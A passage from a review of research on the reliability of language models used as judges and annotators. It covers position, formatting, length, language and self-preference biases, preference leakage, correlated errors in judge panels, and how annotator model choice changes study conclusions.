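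Other recent results are less uniform. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons. In 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first.

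By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a position bias of at most 0.04 for five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. This score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. If there are no ties, the 0.125 for Flash in the other study would be 0.25 on this scale. The results probably differ because Soumik measured position bias on identical answers, where a judge can call a tie. Order did affect verdicts on pairs of different answers. GPT-4o called a tie in 14 of 400 comparisons when asked once, and the count rose to 83 when contradictory verdicts in the two orders were also treated as ties.

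The effect of answer order also depends on how software extracts the verdict. Some pipelines save money by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the judge's first token instead of generating a written answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found 924 pairs for which the judge would have started with a word other than "A" or "B". On these pairs, swapping the answers changed the first-token verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer out. The shortcut barely affected accuracy in most conditions, so a check against reference labels could easily miss the problem.

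This may be relevant to a result from Lukassen and colleagues. They also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. All eight had a position bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100, although several were built on current ordinary language models. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the missing explanation or the way the verdict is read causes the bias.

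A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is often a poor one. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdict agreed with the benchmark's reference on 60 to 69% of the pairs where swapping made no difference, but on only 47 to 51% of those where it did, which is about as good as guessing. Yet *Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that these verdicts are not always guesses. It had models choose between a research paper and a copy with a planted flaw. When the more capable models chose correctly in only one order, their explanation in that order identified the flaw in over 86% of cases, according to another model. The order apparently affected whether the judge noticed the flaw.

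### A quiet judge can be insensitive

In their main experiment, Usami and colleagues tested for both dark current and sensitivity using the same 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which each task has a preferred answer and rejected ones. The judge compared the preferred answer with an exact copy of itself and, separately, with a rejected answer of similar length. It received either a neutral instruction to pick the better answer or a strict one to pick a winner only if the advantage was material.

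| Judge | Instruction | False preferences on copies | Picked the preferred answer | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

Zero errors in 102 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.9%, because 0.971 to the power of 102 is about 0.05. This was below the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance, so all four configurations passed. They had also required a lower bound of at least 75% on the rate of picking the preferred answer, and both strict configurations missed it, one by only half a percentage point. Testing only with copies would have shown no difference between the four configurations, and even a judge that can't detect real differences could pass such a test.

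With Qwen2.5-32B, the strict instruction raised the number of ties from 1 to 67 out of 204 verdicts but reduced the number of wrong choices from 35 to 16. When the model picked a winner, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% under the neutral instruction. Someone who can send ties to a human reader might therefore prefer the strict instruction. With Qwen3.6-35B, it increased both ties and wrong choices.

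A judge can be sensitive to real differences and still fail the test on identical answers. When Usami and colleagues reran the 102 tasks with gpt-oss-120b and the neutral instruction, it picked the preferred answer 89% of the time but showed a false preference between identical answers in two tasks. Two errors in 102 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%, which is over the limit. Both new judges in the rerun passed the two tests under the strict instruction, so the earlier failures were specific to particular configurations.

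A judge's average score can hide insensitivity to one kind of task. On another 485 tasks, a version of Qwen3.5-35B had no false preferences between identical answers, and under the strict instruction it picked the preferred answer in 80% of calls, enough to pass. But on tasks that required following a precise instruction, it did so in only 58 of 154 calls, or 38%, compared with 88% across the other categories. Ties count as misses, so 38% does not mean that the model did worse than a coin toss. The neutral instruction raised the figure to 91 of 154, still well below the average. Although this judge passed both tests, a developer who used it to compare how well two models follow instructions would get a poor measurement.

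### Style and length

To measure the effect of formatting, Soumik had a model write 50 answers, each in two versions with the same content. One version was in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always won.

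Soumik tested the effect of length with 50 pairs in which a model had been told to expand a short answer without adding facts. The table also gives results for a more elaborate "combined" prompt and each judge's agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs of chatbot answers.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length, plain prompt | Preference for length, combined prompt | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement with people, combined prompt |
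|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Three preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned towards shorter ones (−0.12). With 50 pairs and few ties, chance alone gives these scores a standard deviation of about 0.14, so Claude's result could easily be noise. Lukassen and colleagues provide better evidence that judges can differ in whether they favour longer answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five of their 2026 judges marked it down, even when the padded answer was the better one.

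A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it is more complete. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs, so the judges that preferred padded answers could also detect missing content.

### What debiasing prompts change

Soumik compared nine strategies, including the plain prompt, asking in both orders, giving the judge a rubric, making it reason step by step before its verdict, and taking a majority vote of several calls. The combined prompt in the table uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning, asks in both orders, and counts contradictory verdicts as a tie. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash. Both gains remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but Llama's gain of 4.5 points did not.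 Agreement hardly changed for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o.

The gains did not come from removing the biases. Under the combined prompt, the preference for markdown stayed at 0.74 for Gemini Pro and rose to 0.73 for Claude, and the preference for length increased in four of the five judges. Reasoning without the rubric reduced the preference for markdown to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and 0.49 for Claude. No strategy reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

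Some of the improvement may come from counting contradictory verdicts as ties. People called 24% of the 400 pairs a tie, while every judge except Claude did so for only 3 to 4% with the plain prompt, so the rule brought the rate closer to the human one. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is always clearly better, the same rule replaced correct verdicts with ties. Asking in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. Step-by-step reasoning was safer, and raised Claude's accuracy on the benchmark from 74% to 87%.

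Correcting for a single bias can also cause new problems when a developer trains a model on the corrected scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalized length. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty had not raised confidence or lowered accuracy. Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed this problem, because it appears only in the answers the model learns to give under the new reward.

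### Answers in different languages

Translation is another way to change a text while keeping its content. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Seven judges, told to ignore the language, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in subjects such as psychology and economics than in mathematics. This loss of sensitivity would make it harder to tell which of two Yoruba chatbots is better, but it would not favour either.

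The judges also showed a preference on mixed pairs. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in French. If English is correct in half the pairs, the judge picks the English answer 60% of the time overall, from 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. Most of the judges favoured English in this way when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question.

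A possible explanation is that judges favour text they find easy to predict, and they predict English best. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing two regressions:

preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity)

preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity) + a term for each language

Perplexity explained only part of the preference. The correlation between the two was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. For M-Prometheus, a judge built for multilingual use, adding language terms to perplexity improved the prediction considerably for Yoruba and only a little for Chinese.

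Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test. To separate an answer's content from its phrasing, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style before they computed its perplexity. Any noise from this step makes perplexity look less important and shifts part of its effect to the language terms. The result shows that perplexity, as they measured it, does not explain the preference for English, but it is weaker evidence against familiarity in a broader sense as the explanation.

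### How preference tuning could produce these tastes

Preference data often favour certain formats. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind several public reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list or similar structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the scores s₁ and s₂ of two answers determine the probability that people prefer answer 1:

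P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

To reproduce the 65.5%, the reward model has to give structured answers a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. Converted to a probability, that bonus correctly describes people's choices. But if two answers are otherwise equal and the software reports only which one has the higher score, the structured answer wins every time, even though the annotators' preference for structure was mild.

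Experiments confirm that preference data can cause such biases in reward models. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added biased examples to a preference dataset that had no format bias. Examples amounting to less than 1% of the data were enough to give the resulting reward model a strong format bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced such biases by retraining reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was labeled as worse. The models' disagreement with human verdicts fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers and 17.1 for answers full of jargon, but by only 3.4 for long ones.

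Nobody has shown that the judges in Soumik's table acquired their preference for markdown this way. Most of their developers do not publish the preference data, and a prompted chat model is not a reward model, even if a reward model helped to train it. Pretraining may also contribute, as it did to the word preferences that Christian and colleagues traced to the base models.

### Preferences that may be legitimate

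Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so people may prefer it too. Soumik and one other person compared 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the human figure is uncertain. In a larger study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, with three people judging each pair, people chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did. Retraining the models to favor structure less increased their disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%.

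The topic matters too. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred markdown in every mathematics pair but had no overall preference in creative writing, roughly as one would expect if it were responding to readability. Formatting is part of what a judge should measure if its task is to predict which answer readers would like, but it is a source of error if the task is to compare factual content, even when readers like the formatting.

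The planted change may also differ from what the researchers intended. In 16 of Soumik's 50 length pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer in those pairs was the original. Lukassen and colleagues had a model rewrite answers in an emotional tone, and the rewrites changed many verdicts, even among the 2026 judges. But the original answers differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite can easily reduce. Lukassen and colleagues note that only rewrites with the same clarity could show how much of the effect is due to tone.

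Many tests add a fake citation only to the worse answer, to see whether the judge falls for it. This placement can completely hide a bias against citations. The typed decision models marked cited answers down, so the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation, which looks like good judgment. When the better answer had it, accuracy fell to 41%. Marking cited answers down may be partly reasonable, since the citations were invented and some were implausible.

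Lukassen and colleagues also added a sentence saying that the writer of one answer was, for example, a refugee or a woman. This changed no more verdicts than a sentence saying the writer was a software engineer. The test did not vary names, dialect or subject matter, which are how a writer's identity usually shows in real text.

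## Whether judges favour text from themselves and related models

In many evaluations, the judge wrote one of the answers it rates, or shares a developer or training data with the model that did. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate such text higher than its quality warrants. It is harder to measure than position bias, which can be tested by swapping the order of two answers without changing their text. Testing for self-preference involves comparing texts by different authors, and these may really differ in quality.

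### Why a win rate is not enough

Suppose a model writes the better answer in 70% of its comparisons with other models and, as a judge, always picks the better answer. It will pick its own answer 70% of the time without any bias. The obvious remedy is to subtract the share of wins that the model deserves, but ordinary mistakes can distort that difference too. If a model writes the better answer in only 20% of comparisons and picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, regardless of the author, it will pick its own answer in

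0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of comparisons. That is 12 points more than it deserves, although authorship plays no part in its verdicts. With the same error rate, the stronger model would pick its own answer 62% of the time, 8 points less than it deserves.

A convincing study of whether judges favour their own text needs a measure of quality that is separate from the judge's verdicts, and some control for the judge's errors. In mathematics and programming, software can check which answer is correct. For open-ended questions, researchers use human labels or verdicts from other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as outside judges. Researchers can also compare answers of similar quality, or have different judges assess the same answers.

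### The same answers with different judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answers fixed. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without the authors' names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers computed

self-preference = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's author)

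Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had positive values, with an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table shows five of the judges.

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer | Self-preference in places | Self-preference in points (0 to 5 scale) |
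|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Both win rates and scores can mislead as measures of a judge's bias towards its own answers. By win rate alone, Opus would look like the most biased judge, but the other judges also ranked its answers first. The Qwen models would look unbiased, because their answers usually lost even when those models were judging. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, presumably because it marks everything strictly, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher than the others did.

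However, no answer can rank above first. The other judges placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. Sol's answers had more room to rise, so these figures can't show that Opus is less biased than Sol.

The measure also uses the other judges' average as the standard of quality, and the doctors' review of the answers was unfinished. If one model had an unusual but medically sound preference for cautious advice, it would write cautious answers and rank such answers higher, and the measure would count this as self-preference.

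Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied the same idea to model families. They used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and collected 9,312 verdicts on pairs of answers, with no judge rating its own. The average support that judge j gives to candidate family c can be written as

support = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b is the general strength of the candidate's answers and g is the extra support from this particular judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it looked neutral. But both comparisons include b, and Qwen's answers were stronger than Yi's.

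Comparing how different judges score the same family removes b. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%, so Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from their own judge. Llama gained 3.4 points and Gemma 8.4. For 248 pairs, the researchers also had a verdict on which two people agreed. Adding these verdicts to their statistical model did not shrink the family effect. However, the two people agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so small differences in quality could remain unaccounted for.

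### Twenty models on matched pairs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on answers matched for quality. Each model answered 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers to a prompt as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The bias is

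(share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (baseline)

The baseline comes from pairs of equally good answers written by two other models. The researchers choose one answer in each pair and count how often the judge picks it in both orders. This adjusts for judges whose verdicts often change with the order.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured its own answers most, picking them in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own least, picking them in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

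More capable judges were not less biased. Yang and colleagues measured how often each judge recognised the better answer when the gap in quality was large. LongCat did best, at 87%, and also had the strongest self-preference. The correlation between this ability and self-preference, calculated from the published figures for all 20 models, is about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Grok 4 Fast were capable and nearly neutral. Llama-3.2-3B was also nearly neutral, but only because it hardly ever picked the same answer again when the order of the two answers was swapped.

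The matching is rough, because the two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the individual answers, so many "equal" pairs must contain a real difference. Yang and colleagues also argue that the baseline removes general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, but it can't do this fully. A judge that always picked the longer answer, and wrote longer answers than any other model, would pick its own answer every time. In pairs by other models, the designated answer would be the longer one half the time, so the baseline would be 50% and the measured bias 0.5, even though the judge would favour an equally long answer from any model. Some of the reported bias may therefore be a preference for style or length, and Claude's negative value may mean that it writes in a style it does not favour as a judge.

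### Comparing wrong answers with other wrong answers

Research on self-preference grew after Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own news summaries and also favoured them, and that the two tendencies were correlated. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated that experiment and three later ones with a control for ordinary mistakes. They selected questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

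self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

The second term matters because a model often judges badly on the same questions it answers badly. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers with 34.1%, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. The small Llama-3.2-3B picked its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time and other models' 35.7%, so its apparent bias disappeared. Over all 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference remained, and about half of the individual tests lost statistical significance. On the news summaries from the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's.

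This is a strong objection to any study that only counts a judge's votes for its own wrong answers. But a judge that picks a wrong answer a third of the time is still a poor instrument, whoever wrote the answer. The control may also remove too much. The models tested included several sizes of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and if some replacement answers came from the judge's own family, the subtraction would hide a preference for the whole family. The preference that remained after the subtraction was mostly in larger models. For Llama-3.3-70B, 23 of the original 65 points remained on a test of general knowledge. Some samples were small, though, and the result for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics was based on only 20 wrong answers.

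Ordinary ranking mistakes could also explain part of what Ansari and colleagues found. A weak judge ranks less accurately, which moves bad answers, including its own, towards the middle. A strong judge ranks its own good answers near the top, while less accurate judges place them lower. Both would seem to favour themselves. But such mistakes can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges placed its answers at about 4.7 on average, close to the middle of the eight ranks, while Sol placed them at about 1.7.

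### Training on a judge's text

Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing model, then use the existing model to judge the new one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives the new model an advantage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of the same "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

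The leakage score is based on how far a student model's win rate, when judged by the model that generated its training data, exceeds its average win rate under both judges. If GPT-4o generated the student's data and gives it a 60% win rate, while Gemini gives it 40%, the average is 50%. The excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of that average. The score is the mean of this relative excess for the two students.

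| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over two benchmarks. Because the students started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same prompts, the differences must come from the generators' text. A student that was better overall would win under both judges, so it would not raise the score. The effect also grew as the generator's text made up more of the training data.

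GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage between them, which suggests that the two judges give high scores to much the same features. Using a different developer's model as the judge would not have removed a bias that both models share.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also be related through their mistakes, even if neither learned from the other's text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as agreement beyond what two models' accuracy would produce by chance:

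similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right on half of a set of four-option questions should agree on the correct answer a quarter of the time and on the same wrong answer a twelfth of the time. Their expected agreement is therefore one third. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 60% of the questions, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

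Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between 9 judges and 39 other models on multiple-choice questions. The models then answered the same questions in free text, and the judges marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The marks correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Much of this reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

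A judge without an answer key can favour itself and models that share its mistakes just by marking answers against its own. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It would give itself 100 points instead of 80. Suppose another model answers 60 of those 80 questions correctly and gets the remaining 20 of the 100 wrong, as the judge does. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the judge gives the other model 72 points instead of 60.

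*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and also for pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overrated models weaker than that model, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

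### Recognition, familiarity or shared standards

Self-preference has three main explanations. A judge may favour its own text because it recognises it. It may favour text that it can easily predict. Or the judge and the model that wrote the text may have learned the same standards for a good answer, and the same falsehoods, from the same data.

The explanation with the weakest evidence is that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. If this were the main cause, telling judges which model wrote each answer should normally increase the bias. When Ansari and colleagues did this for 200 questions, the average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This doesn't exclude recognition, because the judges might already have recognised their text, or might have corrected for the name. But judges also favour text from other models in their family and from student models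 trained on their output. Li and colleagues report that judges had difficulty recognising their own students' answers.

Familiarity has more support as an explanation. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges rated low-perplexity text, which is easier to predict, more highly than people did. Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge predicted the answers it compared. The typical perplexity was about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for the rest. Adding perplexity to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. They don't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, since something else could make text both easier to predict and more highly rated. They also used only the first 400 characters of each answer.

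Shared standards would make a judge both find a text predictable and favour it. A model trained to value numbered steps, for example, will write them, predict them easily and reward them as a judge. *Preference Leakage* provides the clearest causal evidence here, because changing only the training text changed which judge favoured a student model. *Beyond the Surface* also found that both the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference. Neither result separates the effect of shared standards from that of familiarity, because a student that learns from a judge's text will also write text that the judge finds predictable. To separate them, researchers would have to vary predictability while keeping quality fixed, as Awuni and colleagues propose.

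Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is a weak safeguard under either of the two better-supported explanations. Excluding a model from judging its own answers does not remove the advantage of related models.

### How much a panel of judges adds

A common response is to let several models vote. If k judges have errors with the same variance and every two judges' errors have correlation r, the variance of their average is

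(variance of one judge / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The panel therefore carries as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges, a number called the effective sample size. As k grows, it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlated among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with the same individual error patterns but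 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views on ambiguous items, but the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%, almost as much as the panel. However, identifying the best judge requires labels, and the panel beat the average judge by about 4.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation of their errors to 0.46.

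Stronger judges don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. The three were right 92% of the time on average. With independent errors, a majority of three such judges would be right in

0.92³ + 3 × 0.92² × 0.08 ≈ 98%

of cases. The actual majority was right in 93.3%, because the errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.41 independent judges. Models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same one. A panel of copies is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest version only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

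Ignoring the correlation can also produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers, collected votes from a panel of ten, and tested whether one side was significantly better. In up to 28% of these draws, the difference was significant when they counted every vote as independent evidence, but not when they counted each pair once.

Adding different kinds of judges helps to some extent. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel was right in 91.5% of cases, slightly less often than the three strongest models alone, because the small models made more mistakes of their own. The mix of model families also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a panel balanced across families with one in which a judge was related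 to one of the contestants.

Weighting the votes better gains little. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with weights set using the correct answers. *CARE* instead models each score as a mixture of true quality and shared influences, such as a preference for long answers. Such a method can discount an influence that affects some judges more than others, but if all the judges share a preference equally, no method can separate it from quality using their votes alone.

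## Repeating a study with a different model, prompt or version

A researcher who can't check every label can still repeat the study with a different model, version or prompt, keeping the texts, the question and the statistical analysis the same. If the conclusion changes by more than it does between repeated runs with the same instrument, the instrument must be the cause, because nothing else varied.

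In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) repeated the analysis of two published studies. One was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Trained graders had scored the children's essays, and by their scores the programme had an effect of 0.44 on the social studies essays. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the same essays by the same rubric and reran the analysis. The effect was positive with all eight models, but ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

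The other study concerned Russian state television. Its human coders had linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad, by about 24 percentage points. Two gpt-oss models reproduced this finding, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite result, with officials more often blamed for bad news. Gemma and the larger gpt-oss model disagreed on about half of the news items.

The usual check against human labels would not have predicted these results. In the essay study, the larger gpt-oss model correlated best with the human graders (0.73) but found a modest effect. Gemma came closest to the published effect, although its correlation with the graders was only 0.65.

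Yang and Wang use a simulation to explain why. Half of 10,000 patients receive a new drug, and an annotator reads every patient's notes for signs of an adverse reaction. The drug's true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
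| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

About half of the treated patients and 30% of the others have a reaction. An annotator that misses a quarter of the reactions in treated patients marks a reaction in only about 37% of those patients, but still in almost 30% of the others. The measured gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8. Accuracy doesn't show this because it ignores which group the errors occur in. The least accurate annotator in the table distorts the gap less than either of the other two.

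### Thousands of hypotheses, eighteen models

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that each compared two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones.

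They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. A conclusion based on a model's labels counted as wrong if it differed from the conclusion based on human labels about whether the difference was significant, or about its direction. The paper calls this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but "LLM hacking" also covers accidental errors.

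| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The rate of false differences covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover the other hypotheses. The overall risk weights both groups equally, so it is half the sum of the three rates.

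The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The smallest did so about half the time, hardly better than random labels. Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced as many false differences as the one-billion-parameter version. Random labels produced far fewer, which suggests that the models' errors often differ between the groups of texts. Even when a model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41 to 77% on average.

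Some of these errors are technicalities, such as a "false difference" where the human labels give a p-value of 0.051 and the model's labels give 0.049. As the p-value from the human labels approached 0.05, the rate of false differences rose to almost 70%. But errors were also common far from the threshold. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the 31% figure may not hold for current ones.

Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to find what predicts a wrong conclusion, but it explained only 15% of the variation. Of that 15%, 57% came from whether the human labels showed a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from the distance to the significance threshold, and 8% from the accuracy of the labels. Prompt style accounted for about 0.1%. Higher accuracy generally helped, but on one task some configurations with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

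### Why prompts matter little on average and can still decide a result

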